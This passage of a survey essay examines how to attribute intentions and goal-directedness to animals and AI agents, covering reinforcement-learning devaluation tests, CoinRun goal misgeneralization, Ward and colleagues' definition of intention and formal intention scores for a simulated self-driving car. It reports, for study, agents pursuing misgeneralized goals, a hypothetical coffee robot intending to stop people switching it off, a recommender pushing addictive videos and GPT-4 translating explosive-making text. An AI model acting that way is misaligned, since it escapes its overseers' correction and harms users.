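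That is a strong argument about evidence. If an animal fails the test, its behaviour gives us no good reason to say that it has goals, though it may still have them.

### Frankfurt's spider

Harry Frankfurt thought that an animal can act without having a belief about means and ends. In a 1978 paper he compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy is moving with strings. The legs may move in the same pattern, but only the first spider is walking. Frankfurt assumed that spiders don't have intentions or reasons, so he explained the difference by saying that the first spider guides its own movements. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* presents the example as an objection to Davidson, who held that intentions or reasons distinguish actions from things that merely happen.

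On Frankfurt's view, the rat that has been rewarded for 500 presses is still acting when it presses the lever, even though it won't eat the food. Nobody is moving its paw, and it can presumably adjust its reach if the lever is a little further away. But it lacks the aim of getting that food. So the devaluation test can show that an action lacks this aim without showing that it is not an action.

Spiders may not be as simple as Frankfurt assumed. *Portia labiata*, a spider from the Philippines, hunts spitting spiders, which are dangerous to approach from the front. It takes a detour and attacks from behind. In laboratory experiments, a *Portia* that couldn't leap to its prey had to climb down to the floor, walk to the right pole and climb it. If it chooses the route because of where the route leads, it seems to be fitting means to an end. But Frankfurt's argument needs only one animal that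 guides its movements without having intentions, and a simpler animal would suffice.

Some positions fall in between. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that an animal can have reasons tied to a particular context, on what she calls "islands of practical rationality". The rat might understand what the lever is for without being able to use that knowledge anywhere else. *Two kinds of purposive action* goes further and argues that no single model explains every purposive action. This seems more plausible than classing the rat with either a human planner or a sunflower.

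### Two levers in a program

The difference between the two groups of rats closely resembles one in reinforcement learning. A "model-based" policy plans with a model of the world, meaning an estimate of what each action leads to. A "model-free" policy has no such model, and a simple one stores a number for how well each action has turned out so far and picks the action with the highest number.

Suppose the left lever gives a sugar pellet worth 1 and the right lever gives a grain pellet worth 0.6. After each press, the model-free learner moves the stored value Q of that lever a tenth of the way towards the reward r it received:

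Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

The left lever's value starts at 0, rises to 0.1 after one pellet and 0.19 after two, and approaches 1 with practice. The right lever's value approaches 0.6. The planner instead stores which food each lever gives and how much each food is worth. Both programs end up pressing the left lever.

Now both programs receive spoiled sugar away from the levers. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates devaluation by changing the reward from 1 to −1, and the same change works here. The planner changes its value for sugar and recalculates. The model-free learner got the spoiled sugar without pressing either lever, so neither of its stored values changes.

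| | Left lever | Right lever | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs after training | 1 | 0.6 | Left |
| Model-free learner after the sugar is spoiled | 1 | 0.6 | Left |
| Planner after the sugar is spoiled | −1 | 0.6 | Right |

If pressing now produces nothing, the model-free learner's value for the left lever falls with each press, to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. After five presses it tries the right lever. But it would have done the same if the sugar had still been good, so the experiment needs a control group. If pressing still produced the spoiled pellets, the value would fall to 0.8, 0.62 and 0.46, and the learner would switch after three presses. Someone who didn't look at the first few presses could easily mistake the learner for a planner.

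Many policies stop learning after training. Such a model-free policy would keep pressing the left lever forever, while a planner could still change its choice if it could take in the new value of sugar. Researchers can also turn off learning on purpose, which they can't do with a rat. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* describes a simulation that turned off learning before the devaluation test to check whether responding dropped immediately.

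The omission schedule is less useful for testing programs. Suppose pressing the left lever cancels a good sugar pellet that the learner would have received by waiting. If the model-free learner keeps learning and sometimes tries waiting, its value for pressing falls towards 0 and its value for waiting rises towards 1. It stops pressing, except for occasional random presses, and so does better than the pigeon. But it still has no record of what either action produces, so changing its behaviour when the consequences change is not enough to show that it has a belief about them.

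The name of a policy's training method is not enough to predict how the policy will do on such a test. Bush and colleagues found plans in a Sokoban network that had learned by a model-free method. Language model agents can also take in new information without further training. Suppose an agent learns early in a run that a certain script produces a sales report, and the user mentions much later that nobody needs the report any more. If the agent then doesn't run the script, it has combined the two facts much as the rats did. If it runs the script anyway, one would have to check that it had no other reason to before concluding that it failed to combine them.

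### Habit as a kind of intention

People do many things out of habit, and we don't usually conclude that they do them unintentionally. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that the same is true of model-free policies. They compare these policies to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, which is fast and automatic, unlike the slow, effortful System 2. They admit that psychologists disagree about whether the mind really has two such systems, but the comparison highlights that acting intentionally doesn't always involve deliberating first.

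Ashton and Franklin take their definition of intention from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. On this definition, someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a reward for the result could count as wanting it. Training makes an action more likely if it tends to bring about the result, and they suggest this could count as believing that it does and acting on that belief. But they add, "Perhaps we are stretching belief too far."

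The two-lever example suggests that they are. The model-free learner's value of 1 for the left lever doesn't record that the lever gives sugar, so it isn't much of a belief about sugar. The desire is doubtful too, because the learner still presses the left lever when the sugar is worth −1. Past reward explains why it prefers that lever, but the preference doesn't depend on what the sugar is worth now. The learner therefore fails both criteria.

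Ashton and Franklin also consider another of Duff's tests, under which people intend the results whose absence would make them regard their action as a failure. A model-free agent that predicts its own rewards could have something like this reaction. If it expects a reward of 1 from the left lever and gets 0, the difference is −1, which one might call disappointment. This suggestion is better because the prediction belongs to the agent and researchers can measure it. But if somebody secretly replaces the sugar with raisins that are also worth 1, the difference is 0, and the agent registers no failure even though it never got the sugar it supposedly intended to get. So this agent could at most intend to get a certain amount of reward.

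Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent counts as intentional only when considered together with the environment it was trained in. They have a practical reason to want such an account, since the law defines certain wrongs, such as deception, partly by intent. If programs could never have intentions, some of those laws would be impossible to enforce against them. But the reply Heyes and Dickinson gave about evolution can also be made about training, which can fit a policy to its surroundings without the policy representing what its actions achieve.

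Human habits are different because a person can compare what she is doing with what she intended. A woman who sets out on a Saturday to see her sister may find herself driving to the office, but she turns round when she notices. The learner with two levers has no such intention. It may still guide its movements, as Frankfurt's spider does, and on Frankfurt's view that could be enough for it to count as acting.

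## The game player and the coin: a counterfactual test of a policy's intentions

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on computer-generated levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The agent could earn points only by touching the coin, which gave it 10 points and ended the level. It became good at the game, but when the researchers put the coin in random places, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

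An agent that couldn't cope with the new levels would have got stuck or run into enemies. This one played as skilfully as before but went to the wrong place, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation. It sometimes touched the coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, a similar agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the training had apparently given it little tendency to go for coins. In one level it reached the wall and never stopped jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind it.

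During training, the coin was always beside the wall, so an agent going for the coin would have made the same moves as an agent going right. We can conclude from the later levels that this agent was never trying to get the coin only if we assume some general rule connecting what an agent intends with what it would do in different circumstances.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues propose such a rule in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). They define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from acting intentionally. In the simplest version, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been sure to bring about the same outcome.

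For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would be just as happy to leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, which he knew would happen. But he would still have set the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it was only a side effect.

The definition also counts the means to a goal as intended. A robot that fetches coffee may have to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off. The robot could leave out any of these steps that was sure to happen without its help, so on this definition it intends all of them, including staying switched on.

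The simple version fails when an agent has several reasons for acting. Suppose Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and pay less tax. Each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs her 4, so giving is worth 3 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 5. If she were guaranteed any one benefit without giving, keeping her money would be worth only 3, and she would still give. The simple version would then imply that she intended none of the benefits. But if she were guaranteed any two, keeping her money would be worth 6, and she would stop giving.

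Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes where guaranteeing the whole set would make another action just as good, but guaranteeing only part of it would not. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to a pair that meets this condition. The charity also sends her a newsletter, which is worth nothing to her. Removing the newsletter from a set makes no difference, so no set that includes it meets the condition, and she doesn't intend to receive it.

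The last refinement excludes cases where an agent gets what it wanted by luck. Suppose a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield, but sometimes a signal doesn't get through and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it then sails into the mines, the spy gets what they wanted without causing it. Ward and colleagues call each way that chance could turn out a "setting", and require the set of settings, like the set of outcomes, to be as small as possible. This excludes any setting in which the outcome would have happened anyway.

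In the full definition, π is the policy that the agent follows, π̂ is another policy it could have followed, Y is the set of outcomes and W is the set of settings. The central condition is an inequality between expected utilities, meaning the average value of the results to the agent:

E(utility of π) ≤ E(utility of π̂, with Y fixed in W to what π would have caused)

π̂ would have been at least as good as π if it had been guaranteed to produce the same Y in those settings. The agent intentionally caused an outcome in a setting if the outcome belongs to Y, the setting belongs to W, and neither Y nor W could be smaller.

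### The recommender

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a program that recommends videos. Half of its users like comedy and half like drama, and the program has access to each user's preference. It can show a user comedy, drama or something addictive. Users watch if the video suits their taste or is addictive. The program's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

Showing everyone addictive videos is worth 1, while showing everyone comedy is worth only 0.5 because drama fans don't watch it. If drama fans were sure to watch whatever the program showed them, showing everyone comedy would also be worth 1. The program therefore intends drama fans to watch its addictive videos.

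This comparison doesn't settle whether the program also intends comedy fans to watch. They would have watched the comedy, so nothing has to be guaranteed in their case. To reach a conclusion about them, one has to compare the addictive policy with a different one:

| Policy compared with showing addictive videos | Its value | Who must be sure to watch to make it worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Show everyone comedy | 0.5 | Drama fans |
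| Show everyone drama | 0.5 | Comedy fans |
| Show everyone what they don't like | 0 | Both groups |
| Show everyone what they like | 1 | Nobody |

The last row implies that the program does not intend to make anyone watch, because the alternative policy in that row works just as well. The aim of making people watch doesn't explain why the program shows them addictive videos rather than videos they like, since they would have watched those too.

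Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already noticed in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) that intentions depend on the alternatives. In their example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative was another job with the same pay, he intended only to impress her. This seems right for human beings, but it means that anyone testing a machine's intentions has to specify the alternatives.

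### What the definition repairs

Ward and colleagues adapted their definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which has two stages. An agent intends to *affect* something, such as whether a patient lives, if another action would have been as good had that matter been fixed. It intends to *bring about* a particular result if, in addition, it considers that result possible and no other possible result would be better for it. The second stage handles cases like that of a surgeon whose patient dies during a risky operation. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but didn't intend the death.

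Requiring the best possible result is a problem in the recommender example. Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, and that this is the best outcome for the program. The program can't make anyone fall asleep. Yet under the earlier definition it intends these users to "watch", and it doesn't intend the viewing it does cause, because that is only second best. The new definition reverses both results. A sleeping user leaves the app on under every policy, so the new definition excludes that setting. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision causes according to its own model of the world.

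They inherit another difficulty that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner pointed out themselves. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop of track where it hits one person and stops. If "the trolley hits the person" and "the person dies" are separate items in the model, the agent intended to hit the person but not to kill them. If the model has only "the person dies", the agent intended the death. Anscombe would say the action is intentional under one description and not under the other. Whoever builds the model has to choose the descriptions, because the formal definition doesn't specify which to use.

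### From beliefs to behaviour

Applying the definition directly requires knowing what the agent believes and values, which nobody can look up in a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. If it does, and a smaller guarantee would not have changed it, the agent intended the outcome.

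They prove that the two versions agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be "robustly optimal", meaning it would follow a policy with the highest possible expected utility however someone altered its environment. It must also break ties in favour of the alternative policy, so that it follows π only when π is strictly better.

To prove this, suppose the agent gives up π for π̂ once the outcome is guaranteed. The guarantee doesn't affect the value of π, which would have produced that outcome anyway. Since the agent always chooses the best policy, π̂ must now be worth at least as much as π, which is what the inequality requires. Conversely, if the inequality holds, π̂ is at least as good as π once the outcome is guaranteed, so an optimal agent that breaks ties in favour of π̂ will give up π.

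The test depends heavily on robust optimality. A robustly optimal agent notices every relevant change, understands what follows from it, and keeps the same values throughout. Real agents often carry on when there is no longer any point, as the heavily trained rats did when they kept pressing for spoiled food. They also change their behaviour because they are confused or distracted. Applying the theorem therefore requires assuming that the agent has accurate beliefs and a stable goal, even though the behavioural version was meant to work without knowledge of its beliefs and goals. Without that assumption, a change in behaviour is still evidence of intention, but an observer has to rule out other explanations.

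### Did the game player want the coin?

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural version to two CoinRun agents. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of their original agent, it kept running to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin.

The second agent comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the experiment and varied where the coin appeared. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in even 2% of levels made a big difference. If the coin is right in front of such an agent, the agent no longer heads for the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

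Both conclusions are plausible, but the experiments were not quite the test in the definition. That test would guarantee the agent the coin whatever it did, whereas putting a coin in front of the agent only makes the coin easier to get. The test is hard to run in CoinRun because getting the coin ends the level. The experiments are more like moving the cleaning robot's dock, which gives good evidence about a goal but doesn't rule out a simple reflex.

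Ward and colleagues also admit that they didn't check every combination of outcomes. Strictly, the first result shows only that the coin wasn't enough reason on its own for running to the end. The agent might have been trying to reach something like a coin beside a wall, though its habit of running past coins makes this unlikely.

It is also unclear what goal the agent had learned instead. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to find out whether it was trying to move right or to reach the wall, and the results favoured moving right. But the agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that predicted future rewards and helped to train the actor. The critic had learned to assign a high value to the end of the level, while the actor had learned to move right. The actor seems the better place to look for an intention because it controls the behaviour, but its goal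 differed from the critic's.

One can get the opposite answer about the original agent by looking at its developers. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but assesses intent "at the design level", so that an outcome is intentional if it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. The developers designed the training around getting the coin, so on this approach getting the coin would presumably be intentional even for the agent that ran past it. This approach may be useful for deciding who is responsible for a system, but it seems wrong as an account of the agent's own intention because it can't distinguish the two agents.

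### GPT-4 and the banana

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They changed a sentence in the user's message and checked whether the meaning of the answer changed. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results are mainly useful as examples of the method.

In one test, a user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, unless the user was allergic to it. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

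In another experiment, GPT-4 had the goal of making the user say "banana" once. The user asked what to have for breakfast, and GPT-4 asked the user to guess a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed and gave no hints, but if the user had suggested an apple, it still hinted at a yellow fruit that monkeys love.

The apple control makes this test more convincing than the aspirin test. Any extra sentence can change what a language model writes, but mentioning an apple was not enough to make GPT-4 stop. The aspirin test had no comparable control, such as a message adding that the user's sister was in the room.

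Ward and colleagues then made the game harder by telling GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get "monkey" first, hinted at a fruit that monkeys like, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". On their definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

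The most instructive result looked like a failure. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed once the user would have the knowledge regardless of the translation, so applying the definition mechanically implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

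Ward and colleagues give two readings of this. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user mentioned C-4, just as Chisholm's nephew didn't recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. In that case, the observers were wrong about its beliefs, and it didn't intend to teach anyone about explosives. Alternatively, it may have recognised the text from the start and translated it to be helpful, until the mention of C-4 made avoiding harm seem more important. In that case, the mention of C-4 changed its goal, and it may have intended to teach the user.

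On either reading, though, GPT-4 refused for some reason other than the user's existing knowledge. This could be checked by having the user mention C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If the model refused that request too, the mention of the explosive would explain the change in its behaviour, and the original refusal would be no evidence that it had wanted the user to learn anything. The same problem affects every test that changes a model's instructions, because the prompt both describes the model's situation and influences what it is trying to do.

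### The thermostat

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than 20 degrees and leaves it off when sunshine keeps the room warm. Its behaviour changes when the room will be warm anyway, so it seems to pass the behavioural test for intending to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may ascribe intentions to anything that adapts, and say the definition is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

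One could exclude the thermostat because its policy hasn't changed, but that would also exclude the CoinRun agents and GPT-4. The thermostat still follows the rule "if below 20, heat", and the sunshine has only changed the temperature. The CoinRun agents and GPT-4 were no longer learning when the researchers tested them, so they too were applying a fixed rule to a new observation.

A better defence is that the thermostat is far from robustly optimal. If someone holds a lit match under its sensor, it turns the heating off in a freezing room, and if someone disconnects the boiler, it keeps signalling for heat. It responds to its sensor reading, and a wider range of tests would distinguish it from something trying to keep the room warm. However, it is not obvious how wide the range must be, and probably no trained policy would pass every test someone could devise.

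The definition also has no control condition. The man who stopped the reactor by guessing a ten-digit code would have had no reason to type if the reactor had been certain not to explode, and in the one setting where his digits were right, typing them determined whether it exploded. The definition therefore implies that he intentionally caused the reactor to shut down. Ward and colleagues accept that people can intend unlikely results, because otherwise a would-be criminal could avoid the charge of intent by choosing a method that rarely works. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner were less comfortable with such cases and noted that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the jackpot. The man typed with the intention of stopping the explosion, but on Mele and Moser's analysis, that isn't enough for him to have stopped it intentionally.

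Deviant causal chains pose a similar problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose that Davidson's climber had no alternative when his hands slipped, and so did not intend to let go. This gives the right answer, but only because whoever built the model had already decided that the climber wasn't choosing.

The definition doesn't require self-knowledge either. The guarantee resembles Anscombe's example of the camera in the basement, since both concern news that makes an action pointless. But an agent could respond correctly to such news without being able to answer the question "Why?" or having any idea what it was doing.

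### Measuring goal-directedness

The thermostat and a rational planner seem to differ mainly in degree, so a natural repair is to measure how far a system is pursuing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance. It compares predictions made by assuming that a policy pursues a certain goal with predictions made by guessing at random.

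Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If we assume it wants cheese, our best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%. We score a prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move. This prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, and random guessing scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. It would be 0.69, the maximum, if the mouse always went towards the cheese, and 0 if it always went left.

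MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff along one side and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The score fell as they made a policy more random. Even optimal policies scored lower when they enlarged the target from one square to four, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

The measure improves on a yes-or-no answer, but it doesn't solve the earlier problems. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating and not heating also gets the maximum score for each choice. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. On CoinRun's training levels, the goal of reaching the coin predicts the agent's moves just as well as the goal of reaching the end. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this last limitation and suggest that a system's response to interventions might distinguish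 its true goals from ones that coincide with them.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead generate one set of policies by a more goal-directed method and another by a less goal-directed one, then calculate how much more likely a given policy is under the first method. The result depends on which methods they choose, just as Orseau and colleagues' result depends on which agents and devices they compare.

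Another problem is that an agent may fail to reach a goal because it isn't able to, not because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Researchers gave language models tasks with toy blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower from two of them. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was slightly off, so it needed several to get a good estimate. They first tested how accurately each model could estimate a height when that was its only task, and used this to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model should be able to average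 18 cm, and its towers actually average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, among the newer models at the time of the tests in spring 2025, came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times but would proceed for now, then built a poor tower from single measurements. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still performed below its full ability.

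This is an improvement because it separates ability from effort, but it measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing brevity effectively. A low score doesn't reveal what the model intends instead.

### Which cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid where every route ends in a black hole. Even random wandering always "collects" the black hole, so it is unclear whether the mouse has that goal. This isn't much of a problem for MacDermott and colleagues, whose measure is 0 when every action has equally good results.

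Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not tomorrow. Similarly, the CoinRun agent that collects coins might be after coins, round yellow things or the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found the same ambiguity in another agent, which had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, so its choices depended more on colour than on shape. Further tests like this can always narrow the goal down, but they will never exclude every alternative.

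Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. That seems too strong, for the reason Dennett gave when discussing the intentional stance. Researchers choose which goals to test, but their choice doesn't make "coin" predict where one CoinRun agent goes and "right" predict where the other goes.

They are also sceptical about finding goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they infer that networks don't directly encode their goals. This is weak evidence, because two networks can do the same thing with very different weights. The researchers who found plans in the Sokoban network looked at its activity during play, which is a more promising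 place to search.

### The useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behavioural tests with this kind of search. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. It picked up the key and reached the goal in all of these runs.

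The researchers then removed the door, so the way was open whether or not the model had the key. This comes close to the guarantee that Ward and colleagues describe. The model now picked up the key in only 17% of runs, which suggests that in most cases it had fetched the key in order to get through the door.

The key still attracted the model somewhat, even when it had no use. In the grids without a door, 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. In other grids, where a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes to the goal, the model picked it up in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often with a key present (71% of the time) than in identical grids without one (76%).

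Langosco and colleagues had seen a stronger version of this in an agent that earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it didn't need that many. It had learned to treat a means as an end. The language model mostly hadn't, but its preference for the route with the key shows that the difference between intending something as a means and intending it for its own sake can be a matter of degree.

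Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to reconstruct a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The map was sometimes wrong, but the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A move that looks pointless on the real grid may therefore be sensible on the grid as the model represents it. The map provides some of the information about beliefs that the behavioural definition leaves out. To show that the model uses the map, however, the researchers would have to alter it, as the Sokoban researchers did with plans.

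After the model wrote out its reasoning, its activity contained less information about the map and the moves several steps ahead, and more about the next move. Researchers who looked only at the model's activity when it acted could therefore miss much of its plan.

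## The car and the pedestrian: scoring a policy against the best and worst alternatives

Researchers could watch the CoinRun agents play many levels, but an accident investigator usually starts from a single event. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) simulated such an event in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*. A self-driving car approaches a crosswalk on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks its view. A pedestrian steps out and the car hits them. The car may have been trying to hit the pedestrian, it may have been driving carelessly, or the collision may have been unavoidable.

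The simulation is a Markov decision process with about 120,000 states. Each state specifies the positions of the car and the pedestrian, the car's speed, how slippery the road is and whether the truck is there. At every step the car brakes, accelerates or coasts, and the effect on its speed is partly random. The pedestrian also moves partly at random, but tends to use the crosswalk and keep away from the car. Since the researchers know all these probabilities, a probabilistic model checker can calculate exactly how likely a given policy is to cause a collision from any state. It can also calculate the highest and lowest chance of a collision that any policy could achieve.

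### Scope and quotient

For a given state, let P(π) be the chance of a collision if the car follows its actual policy π. P(max) is the chance under the most dangerous policy and P(min) the chance under the safest. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define two measures:

scope of agency = P(max) − P(min)

intention quotient = (P(π) − P(min)) ÷ (P(max) − P(min))

If the chance of a collision could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the car's policy makes it 0.7, the scope is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The policy is three quarters of the way from the safest to the most dangerous. On sheet ice, the possible range might be only 0.68 to 0.72. A policy with a 0.71 chance of a collision would also have a quotient of 0.75, but because the scope would be only 0.04, the quotient would be very little evidence of what the car was trying to do.

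The comparison leaves out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Otherwise the safest alternative could be a policy that never moves the car, and ordinary driving would look dangerous by comparison. As with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the result depends on which alternatives are included.

To score a whole run, the researchers average the scope over its states. They also average the quotient, weighting each state by its scope. If the run contained only the first state above and another with a scope of 0.1 and a quotient of 0.2, its quotient would be (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.2) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.69. A plain average would be 0.475. The weighting makes the run's quotient depend mostly on states where the car's driving could make a difference.

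If the average scope is at least 0.5, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence that the car intended the collision, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence that it didn't. Any other result is inconclusive. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, calls these thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and says that all parties should ideally agree on them beforehand. They might set a higher standard for a criminal trial than for a civil claim. Cano Córdoba claims only to find evidence of intention, partly because a policy that acted at random could also get a high score by chance.

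### From one run to twenty-one

The original run had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of only 0.18. The car drove almost as dangerously as it could have, but even the safest policy would not have made a collision much less likely on that road, so there was no verdict.

The researchers then generated similar scenarios, five at a time, to examine what the same policy would have done if, for example, the road had been dry. They kept the movements of the car and the pedestrian the same but varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there.

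| Scenarios, including the original | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 scenarios, both averages reached their thresholds, and the method counted this as evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian.

That verdict applies more to the policy than to the original collision. The extra scenarios show what the car tends to do when it has a choice, but it had very little choice in the original run. A car could have a policy of hitting pedestrians and still hit one in a collision it could hardly have avoided, just as Chisholm's nephew wanted to kill his uncle and then ran him over by accident. A small scope is a reason to doubt that the car met the control condition on that occasion, and averaging in other scenarios doesn't remove the doubt.

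The researchers also compared this policy with two others. According to the thesis, they designed the first of the three to reach the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, the second to ignore the pedestrian, and the third to drive cautiously.

| Policy | Scenarios | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
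| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

The scores put the three policies in the right order. But Cano Córdoba acknowledges that this demonstrates the method more than it tests it, because there are only three policies and all were designed to behave differently. Cano Córdoba suggests comparing the scores with people's judgements of what each car intended. That would be useful, but Knobe's chairman case suggests that such judgements may partly reflect how bad the outcome was.

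### The driver in a hurry

The method's main weakness is that a policy aimed only at arriving quickly can score like one aimed at hitting the pedestrian. If braking leads to a collision 10% of the time, coasting 50% and accelerating 90%, both policies would accelerate and get a quotient of 1. If the pedestrian were further from the road, accelerating might take the car safely past before they reached the road, and the policy aimed at arriving quickly would score close to 0. The reckless policy in the study scored near the middle, but other policies indifferent to the pedestrian may not.

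Cano Córdoba proves in the thesis that a policy's quotient for avoiding an event is 1 minus its quotient for bringing the event about. The cautious car's quotient for hitting the pedestrian is 0.14, so its quotient for avoiding them is 0.86, which seems right. But the hurried car that gets past early would also have a high quotient for avoiding a pedestrian it was ignoring. The scale runs from trying to avoid a collision to trying to cause one, with no separate place for a driver who is trying to do neither.

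Cano Córdoba replies that recklessness should produce a middling score, especially across varied scenarios, because a malicious driver would wait until the pedestrian was vulnerable and a reckless one wouldn't. This is the right kind of evidence, since it comes from situations in which hurrying and trying to hit the pedestrian require different driving. But the study may not include many such situations, because its scenarios all repeat the same movements and end in a collision. The scores can still reflect the difference, since the score for each state accounts for everything the policy might do from there, including slowing down to wait. Still, it would be better to add scenarios in which the pedestrian starts far from the road. Ward and colleagues' fixed-outcome test addresses the problem more directly, because a car in a hurry would keep speeding even if the pedestrian were certain to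 be hit anyway.

The test can also miss a car that intends to hit the pedestrian. Such a car may fall short of the most dangerous policy because its training ended early, it has other goals, or it learned in a slightly different environment. The thresholds have to be low enough to allow for this, but lowering them makes it easier to mistake carelessness for intent. If the upper threshold had been 0.5, the policy that ignored the pedestrian would have counted as intending to hit them.

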